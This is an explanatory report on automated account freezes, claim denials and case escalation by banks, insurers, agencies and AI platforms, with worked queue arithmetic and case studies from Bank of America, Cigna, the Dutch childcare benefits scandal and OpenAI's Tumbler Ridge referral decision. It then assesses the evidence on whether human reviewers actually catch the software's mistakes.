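The CFPB ordered Bank of America to make three kinds of payment: reimbursement for thefts it had wrongly refused to cover, a lump sum for the harm of being cut off, and more for people who could prove larger losses to an independent administrator. The lump sum spares people from documenting every late fee. The CFPB also barred the bank from making people give up legal rights in exchange for payment. HMRC, by contrast, had paid only 51 people in the Child Benefit case by April 2026. But the CFPB's order came almost two years after the first freezes, too late to help people pay rent while they were cut off.

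The bank argues that everyone in the lawsuit has now received the full amount they claimed, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. Even if they have recovered the stolen money, a family that was evicted may still be much worse off. The plaintiffs are seeking triple damages.

### When appeals outrun the staff

Even well-designed recourse fails if too many people need it at once. Suppose a bank freezes 500 accounts a day, 60% of them wrongly, and 80% of the wrongly frozen customers appeal. The bank then receives 240 appeals a day. If staff can clear 160, the backlog grows by 80 a day and reaches 2,400 after 30 days. A customer who appeals at that point waits 15 days.

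The bank can work out how many freezes its staff can support:

maximum freezes per day = appeals cleared per day / (share of freezes that are wrong × share of wrongly frozen customers who appeal)

Here the limit is 160 / (0.6 × 0.8), or about 333 freezes a day. At that rate the backlog holds steady, but a few busy days will lengthen it. To clear the 2,400 waiting appeals in another 30 days, the bank would have to cut freezes to about 167 a day. If a fifth of thieves appeal as well, the 333 limit falls to 286.

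A growing backlog can also make freezing the wrong choice. Suppose the costs are those in the earlier example and 40% of freezes are right. Even if freezing does no lasting damage, it is better than doing nothing only if release takes less than about 22 days. With the backlog growing by 80 a day, the wait for release passes 22 days in the seventh week.

The bank can raise the limit by hiring more reviewers, improving checks before the freeze, or letting customers lift a block themselves. If better checks cut the wrongful share from 60% to 40%, the same staff can support 500 freezes a day. If half of those who appeal can prove their identity in an app, only 120 appeals a day reach the staff, who can then keep up with 500 freezes with time to spare.

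### Why few appeals don't prove few errors

In this example, 60 wrongly frozen customers a day never appeal. After 30 days there are 1,800 of them, and no reviewer has a reason to open their files. If each stays frozen for 90 days, the average harm of a wrongful freeze rises, and freezing is worthwhile only if the bank takes no more than about five days, instead of 22, to release those who do appeal.

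The people whose reimbursements Bank of America reversed were in a similar position. The bank had investigated their reports and paid them, then took the money back because of the filter. Until at least December 2021, more than a year later, it corrected these reversals only for people who asked it to reconsider. The bank could have learned little from a low number of requests about how many reversals were wrong, since many people may have given up after hours on hold.

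HMRC reopened 507 Child Benefit cases at claimants' request, about 5% of those it had judged ineligible. This figure likewise does not show how many of the other rulings were right.

The capacity formula can make this worse because it lets the bank freeze more accounts when fewer people appeal. The table keeps the share of wrongful freezes at 60% and the staff's capacity at 160 appeals a day.

| Wrongly frozen customers who appeal | Freezes per day the staff can support | Wrongly frozen customers per day who never appeal |
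|---|---|---|
| 100% | 267 | 0 |
| 80% | 333 | 40 |
| 50% | 533 | 160 |
| 20% | 1,333 | 640 |

A bank with a hard-to-find telephone number could therefore freeze five times as many accounts as one whose customers all appeal, without building up a backlog of appeals. To avoid rewarding banks for making appeals difficult, each bank should set its limit on freezes as if every wrongly frozen customer would appeal, which here means 267 a day.

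A random audit, like the one described for benefit rulings, can measure what share of wrongly affected people appeal. If it finds 100 wrongful freezes and only 20 of those customers had appealed, each successful appeal represents about five mistakes. The audit also shows which groups appeal less often. If older customers appeal wrongful freezes half as often as younger ones, the number of appeals understates errors more for older customers.

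When a mistake comes from a faulty rule, the bank should correct every case the rule decided. The injunction required Bank of America to reopen the reports it had rejected solely because of the filter, whether or not the cardholder had asked. People who had not yet proved their identity had 45 days to do so or lose the claim, and the bank had to write to them every week for five weeks. The deadline protected the bank against impostors, but some genuine cardholders must have lost their claims because of it.

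### Whether notice and reasons help fraudsters

Banks often object that explaining a freeze teaches criminals how to avoid the next one, and that easier appeals give them another chance at the money. According to ABC7 News, Bank of America told the court that reopening claims would put "staggering amounts of money back into the hands of criminals", while admitting that it had also rejected many legitimate cardholders. The fraud was very large, with California's state auditor putting fraudulent unemployment claims at nearly $10.4 billion as of January 2021.

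Telling a customer that their card is frozen gives away little, because a thief will find out the next time the card fails. Explaining why takes more care, but the bank can say which transaction it doubts and what evidence would settle the matter without revealing the score, threshold or combination of signals behind its decision. People could easily work out a rule such as rejecting every report of theft at a cash machine anyway, by comparing a few of the bank's letters.

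Identity checks also help honest customers more than impostors. Being told to bring identification to a branch is of little use to someone who collected benefits in a stranger's name, unless he has convincing forged documents. An identity check does not catch a genuine cardholder who lies about a withdrawal she made herself, but the bank can let her spend her benefits while it investigates. Bank of America combined the decision about the disputed withdrawal with the decision about access to the account, so an honest person who reported a theft could lose both the stolen money and access to the rest.

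The invented queue can be used to estimate how much clear notices would have to help criminals before secrecy became the better policy. If the notices let the 240 customers who appeal each day regain access after one day instead of 15, they would save those customers about £202,000 for each day's freezes, at £60 a day. With £2,000 at stake in each fraud, the notices would have to help about 100 of the 200 real thieves frozen that day get away with the money before the losses outweighed the savings. Details of the detection method might help that many, but an instruction to bring a passport to a branch almost certainly wouldn't.

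Because some investigations need secrecy, the injunction let the bank keep reports closed if it had frozen the account because of a court order, information from law enforcement or an investigation of the individual cardholder. In the last case, the bank still had to tell the cardholder about the freeze and explain how to respond. The filter's result alone did not qualify for any of these exceptions, so the bank needed evidence about the individual before it could refuse to reopen her case.

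## Freezing accounts, denying products and escalating cases

A bank that has doubts about a customer has many options short of freezing her account, and most would harm her much less. Insurers with doubts about a claim and platforms with concerns about a user also have a range of responses. Whether an institution can let software act alone therefore depends on how harsh the response is.

### From a password prompt to a fraud marker

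A bank could divide decisions about a suspicious account in this way.

| Step | What an honest customer loses | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Extra authentication | A minute or two | Software |
| Hold on one payment | Some time, and occasionally a purchase | Software for the first day, then a person |
| Spending limit | Large payments and new recipients | Software for a few days, if rent and bills still go through |
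| Freeze | All access, including money for food | A person, unless honest customers reliably get back in within a day |
| Closure | The account | A person |
| Fraud marker shared with other firms | Accounts and credit elsewhere, perhaps for years | A person with evidence of what the customer did |

Asking for a code or a face scan inconveniences customers so little that software can do it on weak evidence. The check stops a thief who has the customer's password, but not a scam like the one in The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*, in which a 64-year-old woman lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

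A spending limit blocks large payments to new recipients, which criminals most want to make, while still letting the customer buy groceries. It is better than a freeze when an investigation will take several days. The bank can set the limit to lapse after three days unless an analyst renews it. Software can reasonably freeze an account if the evidence suggests that a thief controls it and honest customers can regain access quickly. The easiest way to restore access quickly is to let customers lift the block by proving their identity, as with the block Bank of America adopted in 2021.

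Banks don't need to automate account closures, because a bank that has already stopped the payments gains nothing by closing the account overnight. Recording a fraud marker that other institutions can see does the most harm. In Britain, members of the fraud-prevention body Cifas record these markers against suspected fraudsters in a shared database, where an entry can stay for six years. Cifas tells members not to refuse an applicant because of a marker alone. To record one, a member needs evidence clear enough to report the conduct to the police with confidence. A fraud score of 0.93 falls well short of that standard, because it only measures resemblance to past frauds.

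### When waiting can't be undone

Speed matters most for instant payments, because the money arrives within seconds and a criminal can move it through several more accounts before the victim notices. A bank that releases a payment while the case waits for an analyst has in effect decided not to stop it.

A hold keeps the money in place, but it prevents a loss only if the bank discovers the fraud before the hold ends. Let c be the cost of the hold to an honest customer, M the loss if a fraudulent payment goes through, and q the chance that the bank recognises a fraud in time. A hold is worthwhile when the probability of fraud, p, satisfies:

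p > c / (c + q × M)

For the £4,800 transfer, suppose the bank could later recover a fifth of the money, so M is £3,840, and a day's hold costs an honest customer £30 on average. If staff phone every customer and recognise 90% of frauds, the bank should hold any payment with more than a 0.9% chance of fraud. If the bank only sends a text message, which most victims ignore, and recognises 5% of frauds, the threshold rises to 13.5%.

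A threshold below 1% can also catch more payments than the bank can investigate. If the bank handles 500,000 payments a day and 2% of them exceed the threshold, staff have 10,000 customers to call. If they can reach only 2,000, most of the other 8,000 holds delay people for nothing. The bank should raise the threshold until it holds only as many payments as its staff can investigate.

### The British payment delay

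A British bank may take up to four business days over a suspicious payment. It has until the end of the next business day to carry out any payment, and DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024) explains that rules in force since October 2024 add a further 72 hours if the bank suspects fraud by someone other than the payer. To use the extra time, the bank must have established reasonable grounds for its suspicion by the end of that next business day, and must need longer to question the customer or a third party, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) adds that the bank may delay the payment only to decide whether to make it, and for no longer than necessary.

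These time limits suggest that software could impose the first day's hold based on a score, and an analyst would have to write down the grounds for suspicion before the bank extended it. The analyst could not just copy out the score, because the extension is meant for further enquiries and she would have to say what the bank still needed to find out.

The bank is liable for interest and charges that the delay causes the payer. That would cover a late fee on a credit card but not the loss of a flat. *FG24/6*, guidance from the regulator, the FCA, also deals with delays to incoming payments, which give the receiving bank a chance to stop money that the sending bank has let through.

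### Singapore's restriction orders

Some scam victims insist on paying even after their bank warns them. In Singapore, victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of reported scams, and officials concluded that existing safeguards were inadequate. The Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, lets the police block such payments against the customer's wishes.

In Singapore, a police officer can order banks to stop a person's outgoing transfers, cash withdrawals and credit if the officer reasonably believes that the person is about to give money to a scammer. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), officers may issue an order only as a last resort, after attempts to persuade the person have failed. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, for a maximum of 180 days. The person can apply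 for money to live on and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the Commissioner's decision is final, so no one outside the police reviews the order under this procedure.

The police had issued only 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). Nine were still in force, two had reached the maximum length, and the police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk. The ministry did not say whether the two people whose orders ran out then paid the scammers, which would be a good test of the law.

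Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. Banks could make these requests unnecessary by automatically allowing small payments and regular bills, but they said this would require significant changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritize it. Individual requests are workable for a dozen people, but a bank that froze 500 accounts a day would soon have to handle hundreds of them.

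Scam cases in Singapore fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026 and losses by 17.9%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. A dozen restriction orders can't explain much of that, and the police credit a range of other measures. They use milder steps, such as text alerts, far more often. The Singapore Police Force's *Infographic for ASCB 2025* reports over 32,800 alerts to more than 26,000 victims. An officer can consider each restriction order individually partly because so few people need one.

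### Letting software approve but not refuse

An institution that doubts an application can ask for a missing document, offer less or charge more, refuse, or refuse and record the refusal where others can see it. A worse offer can amount to a refusal if the applicant can't afford it.

Many institutions could automate most of this work by letting software approve applications alone but requiring a qualified person to make any refusal. For example, an insurer might receive 1,000 requests for treatment a day. Its software approves the 800 that plainly meet the criteria and sends the other 200 to doctors, who alone can refuse them. If each review takes 15 minutes, the doctors spend 50 hours a day on reviews, instead of the 250 they would need to review every request.

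The asymmetry exists because the two mistakes harm different people. An insurer that wrongly approves a treatment loses money and can find the mistake later in an audit, but a wrong refusal leaves a patient who may be too ill to argue without care.

Wrongly approving a request isn't always safer than wrongly refusing it. Unnecessary surgery harms the patient, and a loan the borrower can't repay harms the borrower. A rule that lets software approve requests but not refuse them can also be unfair. If the software immediately approves 90% of qualified patients with long medical records but only 60% of those who recently moved to the country, the recent arrivals have to wait for a doctor four times as often.

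California made the rule law for health insurers with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, and they must consider the patient's own history. Because the restriction concerns medical necessity, software can apparently still reject a claim because the policy had lapsed. The ban on delay is harder to apply, since every request the software doesn't approve has to wait for a person to review it.

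### Who employs the person who refuses

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began testing a similar arrangement in January 2026. Its WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is due to run for six years in six states. Private technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes, nerve-stimulator implants and some knee surgery. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

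Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent. If the share were 15%, refusing a $20,000 implant would earn the company $3,000. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. Both weaken the incentive to refuse but don't remove it. An asymmetric rule protects patients only if the person who can refuse a request is also free to approve it, and a clinician may not feel free to approve when their employer profits from refusals.

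A class action filed against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in November 2023 concerns whether people or software decided to refuse coverage. The company's naviHealth subsidiary used a tool called nH Predict to estimate from earlier patients' records how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. Families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying for nursing-home care on the basis of these estimates, overriding the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

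In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed and dismissed the rest. The insurance documents had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The judge did not decide whether the doctors or the software had made them, and the case moved on to the exchange of evidence.

The 90% error rate that the families allege for the tool is the share of appeals that succeeded, and by their own account only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every patient who didn't appeal was rightly refused, to 99.98%, if they were all wrongly refused.

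### When a refusal follows the applicant

A refusal does little harm if the applicant can get the same product elsewhere. Suppose each of four lenders wrongly refuses 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all four will refuse only about one good applicant in 600. If all their mistakes come from the same faulty record, all four will refuse one in five. If half of each lender's mistakes come from that record, all four will refuse about one in ten.

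European law can treat a credit score as a decision in its own right. When lenders share a score, one mistake spreads across the whole market, so a lender can't assume that a rejected applicant will find credit elsewhere until it has checked whether its rivals buy the same data. Repeated applications may make things worse, because they can leave records on a credit file that later lenders read as a sign of trouble. In health insurance there may be no alternative, because a patient who needs a nursing home this week can't change insurers first and few families can pay the bill themselves for long.

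An institution can reasonably let software refuse a store card to an applicant who gives their age as 15. The refusal rests on a fact the applicant can check and correct, the loss is small, and the refusal needn't go on any shared file. A refusal that rests on a judgement, such as whether a patient still needs care, should go to a person even when the software is usually right.

### What a risk flag set in motion in the Netherlands

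Escalating a case can lead to serious harm, even though the institution has not yet taken anything away. The mildest form puts the case in an internal queue, and harsher forms send it to a fraud investigator, another agency or the police. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, being flagged for an internal queue could lead to years of debt.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority scored benefit applications with a self-learning model that treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials were not told why a score was high, so they did not know what to look for.

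Parents then had to produce detailed records, and the authority could stop their payments while it investigated. It could reclaim the whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid part of the childcare fee. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence. Some cases began without the model, when investigators pursued whole childcare agencies and the parents who used them.

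The tax authority separately kept a blacklist of possible fraudsters that listed about 270,000 people, most of whom did not know they were on it. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim.

The model never made a final decision about anyone. Its flags did so much damage because each later step was harsher than the evidence justified and because the suspicion stayed on file. Even a properly conducted investigation takes up honest people's time. If an agency escalates 1,000 cases at a precision of 10%, and each person spends six hours finding documents, 900 honest people lose 5,400 hours in total.

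Software can escalate a case automatically within the institution if payments still go through, the investigator can see the reason for the flag, and the flag expires unless someone confirms it within a set time, such as 30 days. A person should decide on anything beyond this.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Failing to escalate a case can be far worse. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether to tell the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). In February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself.

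The software found the account eight months before the attack, but people decided against referring it to the police. Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part. The statement Bond quotes does not address whether the investigators recommended alerting the police.

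British Columbia's government has also sued OpenAI, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Whether it could have depends on what the police would have found and done in the summer of 2025. The shooter's chat logs may help answer that question, and OpenAI has lost a bid to keep them secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

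The ban achieved little because the shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed until police had released her name. Closing an account prevents further misuse of that account, but the user can still harm people, and the platform may lose its only way to see what they are planning.

O'Leary says OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, which no longer require a user to have discussed a target, a means and a time, and that it would refer the same account today. She says the company worked on the criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter of 26 February. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not say exactly when the changes took effect. If they took effect before the shooting, reviewing accounts already banned for violence might have led to a referral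 in time. An institution that lowers its threshold for escalation should review the serious cases it closed under the old one.

### How sure to be before calling the police

In 2025, OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, the company told 1130 NewsRadio that it avoids over-enforcement to protect users' privacy and because an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

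Some invented figures show how hard it is to set this threshold. A platform's software flags 100,000 accounts a year for talk of violence, and ten of their users will go on to attack someone. Referring a real attacker to the police prevents the attack one time in five. People would accept 10,000 needless police visits to prevent one attack, so they would accept 2,000 for each real attacker referred. The platform should therefore refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above about one in 2,000.

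Referring everyone fails this test, because only one flagged user in 10,000 is an attacker. If reviewers narrow the list to 2,000 people, including seven of the ten attackers, one person in 286 is an attacker and referring them all is worthwhile. Yet almost all of them are harmless, and few of their conversations would look like an imminent threat. If people would accept only 1,000 needless visits to prevent an attack, the threshold rises to about one in 200, and the platform should not refer the list. Reasonable people could disagree about how many needless visits are acceptable, so a company's private judgement is a poor way to decide.

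British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants one national reporting threshold for all AI companies. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* also cites the shooting as a reason to regulate chatbots immediately. Geist (2026), however, warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a low threshold would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could expose innocent people to police investigations. Geist would first require companies to publish their escalation standards and yearly totals of their reports to police, then set uniform rules if those standards prove too strict.

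Publishing the totals seems right on either view, because nobody can judge a threshold without knowing how many people it catches. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes in general terms how trained staff assess flagged accounts, a small number go to a deeper investigation, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 child-safety reports for January to June 2026 but gives no number for violence referrals. As well as the totals, a platform would need to learn from the police how many referrals involved a real threat.

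Judging by the child-safety reports, about 700 a day, platforms can make some referrals in bulk. A match with a known illegal image is strong evidence of what an uploaded file contains. But a conversation about a shooting could be a plan, a short story or an outburst, and a reviewer has to read it in context to tell which.

On 10 June 2026, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce new duties on online services, including AI chatbots (Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026)). CKOM reports that the bill includes crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, and quotes an advocate who says the bill's effectiveness will depend on how the details are worked out.

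### The three actions compared

| Action | Speed needed | Harm if wrong | Ease of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting an account | Seconds for an instant payment, none for closure | From a minute's delay to weeks without rent money | Easy for a hold lifted the same day, hard once others have reacted to missed payments or a marker |
| Denying a product | Usually days, but hours for urgent medical care | Small for a store card, severe for health care | Easy if an independent provider will accept the applicant, hard if providers share data |
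| Escalating a case | Minutes for imminent violence, weeks for most benefit enquiries | Small in an internal queue, but a police visit or lasting suspicion outside it | Easy until an outsider learns of it, rarely complete afterwards |

One score can also lead to all three actions in turn. A bank's software might wrongly hold a customer's payment on Monday, treat the hold as a warning sign when she applies for an overdraft on Wednesday, and count both when it scores her for investigation on Friday. By then her file appears to contain three pieces of evidence, all from Monday's mistake. To prevent this, the bank should record how each hold ended and remove the flag once it knows the payment was genuine.

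## When human review protects people

Banks, insurers and agencies often leave their harshest decisions to a human reviewer, which protects people only if the reviewer catches the software's mistakes. The account-takeover detector in the earlier example is wrong about 69% of the accounts it flags, so 690 of every 1,000 freezes it recommends would affect honest customers. A reviewer who catches 20% of those mistakes leaves 552 wrongful freezes, and one who catches 80% leaves 138.

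With either reviewer, the bank could truthfully say that a person approves every freeze. But with the slow release in the earlier example, even the better reviewer catches too few mistakes. A reviewer would have to catch about seven in eight for using the detector to do less harm than ignoring it.

### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

The US health insurer Cigna has a system called PxDx that compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses that justify it. When the two don't match, the system sends the claim to a company doctor to refuse. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents obtained by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. At five minutes each, those claims would have taken 25,000 hours to review instead of about 100.

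Former Cigna doctors said they signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one told ProPublica. Each month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these refusals for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor rejected his appeal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although his own doctor had found the deficiency through this test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and ruled, seven months after the test, that it was justified. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal.

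Cigna calls the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says PxDx is simple code-matching without AI, covers about 50 low-cost procedures, and applies only after the patient has been treated. The system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and a doctor whose claim is refused can resubmit it with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also says its medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match and have no incentive to refuse them.

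Much of this is compatible with the reporting. If 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims checked, PxDx paid about 4.7 million others in the same two months. Low stakes and easy resubmission are reasonable arguments for letting software refuse some claims by itself. But they don't show that the doctor's signature added anything. Van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's name and gave a medical judgement, that his test was "not medically necessary".

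Courthouse News reported that in March 2025 a federal judge let part of a proposed class action proceed, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### Following the machine

A Cigna doctor who doesn't open the file has no basis for disagreeing with the software, but reviewers often miss mistakes even with the evidence in front of them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations when one's own judgement would have rejected them. It is most dangerous when the reviewer is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026).

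Wrong AI recommendations can mislead even experienced reviewers. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EDPS, the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, however experienced they were. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and they chose worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Institutions therefore can't assume that explaining a recommendation will help reviewers question it.

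Reviewers can also reproduce a system's biases. In a University of Washington experiment, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, a vendor's summary of the study, says that the 528 participants almost perfectly copied the racial bias in the advice.

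The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a more complicated pattern. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the professionals could earn more by choosing well.

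A third of the professionals made their choices without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but this group followed it as often as the second group followed the fair model.

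Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, and the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet the professionals often went against the AI. Even when it rated one applicant much higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and that people overrode the fair model partly to suit their own prejudices. A high override rate can therefore be a bad sign. Because the experiment used small payments and artificial tasks, it is weaker evidence of how much discrimination to expect at a real bank than of the need for more than warnings and a power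 to override.

### Approval fatigue

People also stop paying close attention when they have to approve one request after another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, originally asked its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test users' attention, Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which the system would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous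 commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

If bank staff caught 13.6% of wrongful freezes, 596 of the 690 would go ahead. Real reviewers might do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake. Anthropic also published the figures to support its August 2026 decision to replace these requests with an automated check as the default on several plans. But the drop over a session should concern any institution that gives one person hundreds of cases a day, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

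Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, but only 3% of single commands. They probably reject some plans because they changed their minds, not because they found a mistake. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

### Disagreeing at a cost

Some reviewers notice a mistake but have good reason not to correct it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

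Targets can have the same effect without a ban. The EDPS reports that staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme were supposed to check the debt notices, but managers set targets for how many they issued, and many employees approved notices without proper review. Cigna's scorecards likewise counted the cases doctors cleared, so a doctor who stopped to read a file would have looked slow.

Reviewers may put their employer first even without targets. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they saw their role as representing their company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer advice on when to override the AI, and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well.

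### Job applicants nobody reads about

Some people may also get careful review while others get none. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. The main finding of its *Recruitment rewired* is that many employers are probably making solely automated decisions, although most of them believed their software only supported a human decision.

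The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. She is trained to review everyone, but in practice she reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. She has weighed up the successful candidates, but the software has in effect rejected the red ones, even though she clicked the button.

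The employers volunteered to take part and the ICO did not audit them, so its findings don't show what share of British employers do this. The ICO also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

### Green's objection and the replies

Some scholars doubt that rules requiring human review can work at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green also found that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that its software works. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the front-line employee who approved the decision.

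Green proposes that before an agency may use an algorithm, it should have to justify using it, produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review. Under this rule, an agency that froze accounts using a detector that was wrong 69% of the time could not answer criticism by having a person sign off on each freeze.

Defenders of review reply that someone has to answer for a decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) argues that human oversight maintains accountability and protects rights. But people should be accountable in proportion to their power. If a manager gives a reviewer 300 cases a day, the manager is more responsible than the reviewer for missed mistakes.

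A better argument for human review is that people can understand circumstances that the software has no data on. The Parliament Magazine notes that child welfare experts have corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. It calls for mandatory tests of human oversight, which is close to what Green wants.

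The evidence against reviewers has limits too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies of oversight are either conceptual or use artificial checking tasks. A caseworker who knows the neighbourhood and can telephone the family may do better than a volunteer looking at a screen, but this would need to be tested.

The affected person also needs someone to appeal to. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises the oversight debate for focusing on the system's operator and neglecting whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it. Van Terheyden received two human refusals before an outside reviewer with his medical record reached the right answer. Unlike approval in advance, an appeal lets the customer supply facts that neither the software nor the first reviewer had. But appeals don't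 help people who never make them, so they can't replace the evidence Green demands that the system works.

### What a reviewer needs

A bank reviewer needs more than the detector's score to judge whether a freeze is justified. She should see the customer's recent payments, the device used and the reason for the flag, and be able to call the customer. If the file contains only what the software used, she can check the software's reasoning but not whether its information is correct. She could also record her own view before seeing the recommendation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which uses the design of the screen to make people think before they accept advice.

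She also needs time. If a careful review takes 12 minutes, she can finish 35 in a seven-hour day. If the bank gives her 300, she has 84 seconds for each, which is too little for a careful review however well she is trained.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling reviewers explicitly that they may override the system, training them on cases where it is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers. A bank, for example, should let reviewers release an account without a supervisor's permission and leave the number of cases they clear out of their appraisals. If reviewers must write a paragraph to release an account but only click once to freeze it, agreeing with a recommendation to freeze is easier than overriding it.

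### Measuring the reviewers

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need testing like any other. Institutions usually test their software but assume that human review is effective. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which people only appear to have control, and recommends checking whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

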